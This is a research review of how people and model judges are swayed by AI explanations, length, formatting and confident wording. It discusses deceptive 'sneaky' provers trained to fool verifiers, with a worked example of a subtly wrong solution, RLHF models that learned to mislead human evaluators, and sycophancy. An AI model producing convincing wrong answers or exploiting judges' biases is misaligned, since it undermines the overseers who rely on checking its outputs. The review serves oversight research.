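If people's acceptance rates stay the same however often the AI is right, the figures from Si and colleagues imply that explanations lead to more accurate judgments than passages only when the AI is right more than 70% of the time. Above 73%, accepting every AI verdict is more accurate than using either. The DeepMind figures are similar, with quotes doing best below about 75% and automatic acceptance doing best above about 76%. The samples are too small for the exact numbers to matter, but a one-sided explanation seems to be the most accurate choice only within a very narrow range of AI accuracy. It may still be worth using to save time.

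A bonus for accuracy didn't stop wrong explanations from misleading people. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among participants who worked unaided, those offered the bonus were right on 67% of the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, compared with 61% of those not offered it. But participants who were offered the bonus and saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided.

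Practice didn't make explanations more useful either. In a later round with more experienced people, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotes no longer helped, and the full output lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A format that helps novices may therefore make experienced overseers less accurate, so results may not carry over even from one group of people to another.

### Whether people and models shift by the same amount

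The model judges saw the answer both with and without an explanation. Comparing them with people who at first saw neither the answer nor an explanation would be unfair, because part of the change in people's judgments would come from learning the AI's verdict. The closest human match is the difference between the DeepMind group that saw the verdict and confidence and the group that also saw quotes and reasoning. It is also useful to compare people who had only the Wikipedia passages with people who also had ChatGPT's explanation, though the second group saw the verdict and the explanation together.

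| Judges | Already in view | Added | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 proprietary models (Cai and colleagues) | Image and answer | Plain justification | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| 8 open-source models (Cai and colleagues) | Image and answer | Plain justification | +0.05 | −0.63 |
| People (Jain and colleagues) | Sentence, verdict and confidence | Quotes and reasoning | ≈0 | ≈−0.2 |
| People (Si and colleagues) | Claim and passages | Explanation with verdict | +0.04 | −0.30 |

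In all four groups, explanations lower the criterion and leave discriminability about the same. The criterion shifts more in humans than in one group of models and less than in the other, so the choice of model matters more than whether the judge is a model or a person. A small open-source judge would probably overstate how much explanations sway people, and a strong proprietary one would understate it.

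This agreement is only suggestive, because the tasks had little in common and only the models judged images. The human shifts are also uncertain. In the DeepMind study, the rates at which the two groups accepted wrong verdicts differed by only about 7 points, which could be chance.

### Explanations that a judge can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check. Its main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path, a person can check the path much faster than they could solve the maze. By contrast, highlighting the words behind an AI's verdict on a film review may show how the AI reached it, but a person still has to read the whole review to check whether the verdict is right.

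Even with the maze, a drawn path makes the answer easy to check only if the path is correct. If it crosses a wall, there may still be another way through, so the person has to solve the maze to find out. An overseer who finds a flaw in a model's argument has a similar problem, because the conclusion may still be true.

Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 earlier results. They judge that explanations let people check the AI's answers in five of these, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either did alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but those teams also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

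The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations people could check. They classified the written arguments studied by Parrish and colleagues as uncheckable and the conversations with a model studied by Bowman and colleagues as checkable, though both studies involved questions about long texts. The difference may be real, since someone in a conversation can ask for the relevant passage, but a stricter test would classify the explanations before running the experiment.

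Explanations can also improve people's judgment of answers. In the more recent *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Greater willingness to accept answers would have raised the first figure but lowered the second, so people must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

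(LSAT questions have more than two options, so someone can reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one. We therefore can't calculate d′ and c from these figures as we can for true-or-false questions.)

The theory can account for this result, because everything needed to solve an LSAT question is on the page, and the reader can follow the steps in an explanation. But the result doesn't fit the table of earlier results, where Fok and Weld class written explanations of logical reasoning as impossible to check. Whether readers can check an explanation may depend on its quality. In the LSAT study, the model's explanations helped more than those written by experts. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

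When people reject a wrong explanation, it is often because the explanation is inconsistent. In the study by Si and colleagues, 41% of the reasons people gave for correctly overruling ChatGPT were that it had contradicted itself. In one case, it labelled a claim about a politician's death and burial false and then listed facts that showed the claim was true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong ones, and that inconsistencies could reduce this reliance.

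Model judges also reacted strongly to explanations that didn't fit the answer. So both human and model judges seem better at noticing incoherent explanations than coherent but false ones. Noticing incoherence will probably protect judges less from wrong answers as models write fewer explanations that contradict themselves.

### Showing the other side

If one-sided reasons make judges too ready to accept an answer, an obvious remedy is to show them reasons for the opposite answer as well. Fok and Weld suggest something similar, using the example of a maze with three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would.

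Showing people both sides removes most of the shift in criterion but doesn't improve discriminability. When Si and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's explanation with one explanation for each side, the criterion rose from −0.76 to −0.23 and d′ stayed at about 0.75. People caught more of the AI's errors but benefited less when it was right. The DeepMind study found the same trade-off with two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, and overall accuracy was slightly lower than with no help.

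Some of the benefit for ChatGPT's readers also came from the model's weakness. In 27% of the reasons people gave for their verdicts, they mentioned that both explanations supported the same answer, although the researchers had asked for opposite ones. Readers wouldn't get this clue from a model that could argue convincingly for either side. On the other hand, Jain and colleagues hadn't trained their fact-checker to argue both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest format, so better and shorter arguments might have helped more.

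Cai and colleagues didn't test two-sided explanations, so the evidence on model judges comes from debates. Kenton and colleagues found much the same trade-off in model judges as in people, while Elasky and colleagues found that a capable critic improved discriminability in some of the pairings they tested. Neither human study gave people an opposing argument from a similarly capable critic. The closest evidence of a real gain in people is an exploratory finding by Recchia and colleagues that two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong.

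A cheaper remedy is to tell the judge to be careful. Cai and colleagues tried it on ten judges that had seen persuasive explanations:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
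| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost to explanations. Two of the ten judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, account for about three quarters of that improvement. Most of the others hardly changed, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the model that will do the judging.

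Warnings about the explanation barely helped the models, and they weren't enough for people either. Jain and colleagues warned everyone who saw the fact-checker's output that it could be misleading, both before the task and next to the output, and people still accepted too many of its wrong verdicts. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but no group saw the output without them, so we can't tell.

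Changing the order of work may help more than a warning. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had model judges compare summaries of a document. The judges first wrote notes on each summary with quotes from the source, which they could not change when they later scored the summaries. This made their verdicts much less sensitive to misleading labels about who or what had written each summary. A judge could similarly record what an image or source shows before seeing the explanation, and researchers could run this procedure with both people and models.

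## Formats optimised for one judge and shown to another

Plausible explanations make many people and models more willing to accept an answer, even when nobody has tailored the explanation to a particular judge. Developers can tailor an explanation by rewarding a model for text that one judge approves of, or by generating many drafts and keeping the one that judge rates highest. Researchers can then show the result to the other kind of judge.

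If this second judge also becomes more accurate, the two judges probably find the same things easy to check. If the text misleads the second judge, the two may share a weakness. If the text has no effect on the second judge, the optimisation has probably exploited a quirk of the first. In the experiments below, the first judge is a model or another automatic stand-in for people, and the second is usually a person.

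### Maths solutions that a small model can check

The fullest experiment of this kind is by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, judges them, and in the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training runs in rounds:

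1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, join the material for the next verifier. Both models then start again from their original state.

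Ideally, the verifier would learn to accept every right solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one from the sneaky prover. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give correct answers, with no verifier.

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was right. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their judgements.

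Training for correct answers alone made the prover much better at maths, but it made people slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems the prover couldn't reliably solve. The solutions grew longer, often working through a problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. The time limit may explain some of the drop in accuracy, since people may not have finished reading, but extra time would help little with an unintelligible solution.

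As the helpful prover was trained against the verifier, people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, though, they did only about as well as they had with solutions from the original, untrained prover. OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), describes the text as easier for people to evaluate, which is true compared with the prover trained only for correctness but not compared with the original one. The training kept solutions checkable while the prover got better at maths. However, the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

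The evidence that solutions written to deceive a model judge also deceive people is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but the result comes from a ten-person pilot that they call potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, although practice should have made them better.

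The later deceptive solutions look harder to catch. In one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. The other steps follow correctly. The verifier missed the error, and a hurried person easily could too.

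### When the model judge is a poor guide

Early in training, the verifier had weaknesses that people almost certainly don't share. It gave a high score to a solution that discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the family members of women who sell lemonade, instead of calculating how many glasses were left. Retraining the verifier on solutions that had fooled it was meant to remove such weaknesses.

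The verifier's size also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues found that training followed similar patterns when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. One prover trained against such a small verifier repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and then gave a man's age as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also led to solutions that were hard to follow. They suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

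If the helpful and sneaky provers write differently, a verifier can also learn to score well by recognising their styles instead of correctness. By the end of training in the first round, a very small classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. This makes it more likely that the later verifiers were responding to the mathematics.

Rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether its answer was right or wrong, did not significantly change how accurately people judged its solutions. This suggests that a model judge's approval may not be enough to keep solutions checkable unless the reward also depends on known answers. But this result also comes from the ten-person pilot, which could easily have missed a modest effect.

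No one seems to have replicated the main result with humans. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that researchers have mainly used these games to train models. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that the version Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, consider settings where legibility to models matters in itself, such as when one model monitors another.

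The closest extension, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), trains one model to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. The system lost no accuracy, and its solutions looked more legible, but the paper leaves measuring the improvement with people to future work. It also suggests that the original loss of accuracy may have arisen partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. If so, making solutions checkable may reduce accuracy less than the 2024 experiment implied.

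### Selecting what persuades a model

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used a simpler version of the design, with passages and four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students. For each option, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence it predicted would best convince a model judge to choose it. People then answered the question after reading only that sentence.

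When the program selected a sentence to support the right answer, the share of people choosing that answer rose from 52.5% with no sentence to 74.6%. When it selected one to support a particular wrong answer, the share choosing that answer rose from 15.8% to 31.1%. If we count these choices as acceptance, d′ hardly changed, from 1.07 to 1.15, while c fell from 0.47 to −0.08. One-sided evidence selected for a model therefore affected people much as one-sided explanations do. Sentences that people had selected for the same purpose worked about equally well (75.1% and 30.4%), so what convinced the model judge was a good predictor of what would convince a person.

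But optimising more closely for the judge made the sentences less convincing to people. Another program tried every sentence on the same model judge and kept the most convincing one. People chose the supported answer 68.4% of the time when it was right and 28.4% when it was wrong, both lower than with the program that predicted the judge's reaction. Perez and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search sometimes finds sentences that sway the judge for reasons people don't share, and that such sentences are hard to predict. The effect didn't appear on a second set of questions, where the two programs did about equally well.

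In their hidden-story experiments, Khan and colleagues had a model select whole arguments by how persuasive it found them. They built 20 debaters from several models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and ranked them by how often they won. More persuasive debaters made all three model judges tested more accurate. In consultancy, however, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

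Selecting for persuasive arguments can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on whether an opponent gets to answer. In debate, the advantage of defending the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, selection helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer, possibly because models already argue well for right answers and gain more from exploring ways to defend wrong ones.

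Even between models, the benefit of selecting arguments carried over only partly. Selection improved debate accuracy less when GPT-4's base version (the model before its training as an assistant) chose the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged them than when GPT-4-Turbo did both. Khan and colleagues attributed this to the two models' different preferences.

The human tests repeated only part of the work. The main one used just the most heavily selected GPT-4-Turbo arguments. In a further 519 judgements, people saw arguments from two debaters that the model judges had ranked lower. People judged these debates less accurately, which agrees with the model result. The two weaker consultants also persuaded people less, with a smaller gap between people's accuracy when the consultant was right and when it was wrong.

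But people seem to have ranked the debaters differently from the models. The model judges' ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 2.1, the middle debater, in about 59% of debates, and that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 in about 69%. Yet people's results were very similar with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and clearly better with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

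This doesn't show that selection itself makes debates more useful to people, because the weaker debaters were also different models on different questions. No human test compared the same debater with and without selection on the same questions. In the first pilot, the GPT-4 debaters used no selection, and people still did about as well as in the later experiments. The questions and prompts also changed, but these results show no obvious large effect of selection on people's accuracy.

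### Training that teaches a model to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training against an imitation of human approval affects people's judgement. They trained one model to answer questions about stories, using two reward models, which are model judges that score answers during training. One had learned from human verdicts on similar arguments and the other from users' general preferences between chatbot answers. They trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate the quick checks that people had made in a pilot. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

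Thirty-five freelancers then judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes each, and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed with training, but people's verdicts did change. The last row of the table is an estimate, explained below.

| | Stories, reward from human verdicts | Stories, reward from general preferences | Programs |
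|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved (F) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in right outputs approved (H) | ≈ −10 points | ≈ +2 points | ≈ 0 |

If the share of right outputs stays the same, the change in H follows from the first two rows:

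change in H = (change in approval − change in error rate) / (2 × share of outputs that are right)

The estimates for the stories, which assume that about half the answers were right, suggest a worse effect than that of plausible explanations. After training, people approved many more wrong outputs but hardly any more right ones. Training therefore made them worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as well as readier to approve. In the first column, their verdicts after training were less accurate than chance.

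People used the full three minutes on story answers both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Before training, the model often argued for one answer and then the other, which helped judges catch its mistakes. After training, it still made mistakes but argued for wrong answers more consistently, so there were fewer contradictions to alert judges.

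Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenge the claim that ordinary training does this. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. As a result, the trained model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't check whether the answers were correct.

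Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. With the new model and the shortened stories, accuracy barely improved but didn't fall, so the original result seems fragile. They didn't repeat the other story version or the human study. They found that the programs had been cut less severely, and doubted that the cuts explained most of the effect there.

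Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story reproduces the situation of people who don't have time to check it. The second point is reasonable for a study of hurried supervision, but a developer who can supply the full story has good reason to do so. The experiment is better evidence about training with a badly informed judge than about preference training in general.

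However, the flaw makes the result more informative about whether a format's effects carry over from one judge to another. A reward model that couldn't check an answer could respond only to how convincing the answer sounded, and the resulting text misled people who could check. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This doesn't necessarily contradict the maths experiment, where training for correctness made solutions harder to judge, because an unintelligible solution can leave people unsure without persuading them that it is right.

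### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and a preference model respond to it. A preference model is a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. This one was used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 and had learned from both human and AI judgements.

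The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each one. They chose the best answer for each misconception using a different preference model from the one they tested. The tested model, the Claude 2 preference model, preferred these answers to corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained why the user was wrong to the agreeable answers, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time.

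Crowdworkers compared the agreeable answers only with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They also tended to prefer the correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. There is no human result to compare with the 95% figure, which may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare corrections gave none.

Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to a misconception being true. People were less reliable on the items rated harder, so the model's uncertainty was a useful guide to where people would have trouble. The participants had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools, and they weren't selected for holding the misconceptions. A user who believes the misconception might find it harder to reject an answer that agrees with them.

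This similarity between people and the preference model is less surprising than the maths result, because the preference model had learned from people's choices. In about 15,000 of the human comparisons used for such training, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. A preference model can therefore learn to favour agreement as well as truth.

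When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the preference model scored it, the model selected more truthful answers. They didn't test this with the crowdworkers. A later review of how researchers measure sycophancy, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), found that current studies don't evaluate how people perceive it.

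### Shared clarity or shared weakness

The maths experiment supports the idea that people and models share standards of clarity. The verifier never saw a human verdict on the prover's solutions, yet training against it kept them checkable for people. But the verifier may only have kept the prover close to its original style, which it had learned partly from human-written mathematics. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that a small model can discover new ways to make difficult work clear to people.

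The other experiments better support the idea that people and models are susceptible to the same things. Sentences chosen to convince a model drew people towards wrong answers as well as right ones, and training against a reward model that couldn't see the story made people worse judges. But the lemonade solution and the less convincing sentences found by exhaustive search show that the model has some weaknesses people don't share.

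These readings are compatible, because what carries over to the second judge probably depends on what the first can check. In the maths experiment, the verifier had the whole problem, learned from known answers and was repeatedly trained on solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers. Optimising for it kept answers checkable. In the story experiment, the reward model didn't have the story and wasn't retrained in this way, and optimising for it made answers more convincing. The experiments also used different tasks and models, so the missing story may not be the only reason their results differed.

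The evidence that human and model judges find the same outputs clear is also narrower than the evidence that they share weaknesses. It comes from short problems with definite answers, which many adults could solve in a few minutes, whereas the evidence for shared weaknesses covers reading, programming and common misconceptions. We therefore have better reason to expect persuasive errors to carry over to difficult work than to expect the same of checkability. Training for checkability also needed known answers, which developers will often lack on the tasks where they most need a weak judge's help.

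None of these experiments directly optimised answers for human judges and then measured whether a model judged them more accurately. Preference models don't fill this gap because they learn to predict which answer people will choose, not whether that choice is right. A format refined through trials with people could therefore still fail to help the model that assigns rewards.

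## Experiments that alter length, formatting and confident wording

A model trained to score well with a judge can exploit any feature that affects the judge's verdicts, even one unrelated to correctness. To find such features, researchers change one surface feature of an answer, such as its length, without changing its correctness. Few studies have shown the same altered answers to both people and models. In those that did, both preferred longer answers but differed in how they judged bad grammar, formatting and expressions of doubt.

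The size of these effects depends on what else the judge knows about the quality of the answers. A cue can determine which of two equally good answers a judge prefers, but have little influence when the judge can see that one answer is wrong.

### Length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people and models judge the same answers. They had GPT-4 write several versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the results by hand. Some versions were right, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each version came in two lengths, about 50 and 100 words.

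The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Claude 1. They picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every version starts at 1000, and the ratings imply how often one version beats another, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

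An answer with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Readers can use the published ratings to compare how much each judge lowered an answer's rating, on average, for each flaw.

| Rating points lost through | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 93 | 154 | 316 | 259 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 | 234 | 504 | 306 |
| Grammar mistakes | 63 | 114 | 613 | 403 |

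All four judges preferred longer answers. Wu and Aji call GPT-4 the most biased towards length and the experts the least, but the models' judgments shifted more in response to every change, partly because people declared more ties. Relative to the penalty for major factual errors, the penalty for short answers was about the same for GPT-4 and the experts. The crowdworkers were the most biased by this measure, penalising short answers almost twice as heavily as major factual errors.

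Some of this preference is reasonable, because a 100-word answer usually contains more than a 50-word one and the instructions mentioned level of detail as something to consider. Wu and Aji therefore also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, the lead of long correct answers over short correct ones fell from 386 points to 42. For crowdworkers it fell only from 121 to 93, and for experts it barely changed (133 and 140). Asking a narrower question thus reduced the effect of length much more for GPT-4 than for people. The expert figures are rough, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

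Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, argue that GPT-4 favors longer answers more than people do. They compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in existing data, without altering any answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of verbosity bias, based on the gap between these agreement rates, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

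Part of that gap would appear even with an unbiased judge, because only one person judged each pair and some of the human choices are mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and people choose wrongly 25% of the time. Then people are wrong in 33% of the pairs where they choose the shorter answer and 18% of the pairs where they choose the longer one, so a judge that was always right would show a gap of 0.15.

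Other preference data show the opposite pattern. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and model judges on multilingual answers, both slightly favoured longer answers, people slightly more than models. In the human votes used in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026), people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. None of these figures isolates the effect of length, because longer answers are often better.

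Adding words that contribute nothing is a cleaner way to test the effect of length, but so far it has mainly been used on model judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same innocuous padding to answers from pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer only 46% of the time in the ordinary version of the test, so its verdicts may change easily for any reason.

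However, a stronger model doesn't always have a weaker preference for longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared short answers with versions that averaged almost three times the length and were meant to add no new facts. Its score is the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge with no preference scores 0.

| Judge | Plain instructions | Told to reason step by step |
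|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length more than the cheaper Flash, and reasoning step by step didn't reduce the preference in any of the five judges. Perhaps a judge that lists each answer's merits finds more of them in the longer one. The test has only 50 pairs, so the values near zero could be due to chance, and in 16 of the pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

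Length also affects narrower judgements, such as how relevant a passage is to a search. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models' relevance ratings changed with a passage's length even when its meaning stayed the same, but changed little with its sentence structure.

No matching padding experiment exists for people. In the closest study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) measured people's confidence in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Anyone who acts on that confidence will accept more answers, including wrong ones. Plausible explanations have the same effect on human and language-model judges.

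Human and language-model judges thus both prefer longer outputs, but it is unclear which group's preference is stronger. Experimenters can mostly avoid the problem by setting word limits, as Khan and colleagues did in their hidden-story debates.

### Spelling and grammar

People and models differed much more over language mistakes. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated long answers with several major factual errors at 861 and long answers with correct facts but bad grammar at 771. The experts preferred the answers with bad grammar, rating them at 1108 and those with factual errors at 892. The crowdworkers rated the two almost equally, with 1025 for the factual errors and 1015 for the bad grammar. One of the answers with major errors recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

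Even spelling mistakes lowered an answer's score by about 270 points with GPT-4, compared with about 34 with the experts and 40 with the crowdworkers. Different priorities don't fully explain this, because the gap remained when answers were judged on language alone. The experts then scored the long correct answers 117 points above the ungrammatical ones, while GPT-4 scored them 855 points above. People either didn't notice many of the mistakes or didn't think they mattered.

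GPT-4's ratings again depended heavily on the question. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the ungrammatical answers at 1018 and those with major factual errors at 794. It had detected many of the factual errors when choosing the better answer overall, but gave them less weight than grammar. Wu and Aji therefore recommend asking separate questions, although this barely helped the crowdworkers, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones.

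Current models rarely make grammar mistakes, so grammar matters little as a cue when models write everything the judge reads. It could matter when a model judges debates between people, whose writing contains more mistakes. GPT-4 and Claude 1 are old models, and newer ones may prioritize facts without being prompted to.

The experiment also casts doubt on treating people as one kind of judge. Wu and Aji measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 and Claude 1 scored 0.51 with each other, but the experts and crowdworkers scored only 0.08, so a model could not have matched both human groups.

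### Markdown

Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, a simple way to mark headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik tested whether judges prefer Markdown by writing 50 answers both in Markdown and in plain prose, with the same content. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

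Headings and bullets can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik therefore showed 30 of the pairs to people and asked which version they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it between 73% and 97%.

This study compares the two kinds of judge directly, but it has only two human judges, and one of them, Soumik, knew what the study was about. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who picked the first answer every time. The two judges agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. With 60 human choices in all, the true human preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%. That range is still clearly below the figures for the most extreme models but not far from the 73%.

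The preference also varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for mathematical questions, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that the models may prefer Markdown in technical answers because structure is more useful there. The human sample was far too small to show whether people's preferences vary in the same way.

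Telling the models to reason step by step reduced the preference for Markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. Removing the formatting from answers before judging them would be simpler and more reliable, and Soumik recommends it for comparisons between models.

Soumik started with a suspected bias and then checked it against people, whereas *Auditing the Judge* (2026) starts with cases where a model and a person chose differently and looks for features that explain them. This method can therefore find cues that nobody thought to test. It then makes controlled edits to answers on which the two agreed, to measure how strongly each feature affects the model's verdicts, and subtracts the estimated effect from later judgements. The researchers found both known and new biases, and the correction reduced the number of verdicts that changed because of them.

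Comparing model judgments with human judgments is a good way to find cues that sway models but not people. It's poorly suited to finding weaknesses they share, because if a person and a model both accept the same confident mistake, their judgments will agree. Correcting a model towards human preferences would leave such a weakness in place.

### Cues attached to the wrong answer

A judge that chooses the neater of two equivalent answers does little harm to an overseer, but a cue that makes it choose a wrong answer is more worrying. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this by asking three recent models to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. For three of the cues, they rewrote both answers to add the cue to the wrong one and remove it from the right one. They took the length test from earlier work. The table gives the share of cases where the model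 still chose the right answer.

| Advantage given to the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Polished formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented references | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Formatting had little effect here. The questions were school mathematics problems, which these models can check, so they could still detect mistakes in neatly formatted answers. Soumik's test used different models, but the contrast with it suggests that formatting matters mainly when a judge would otherwise rate the answers about equally.

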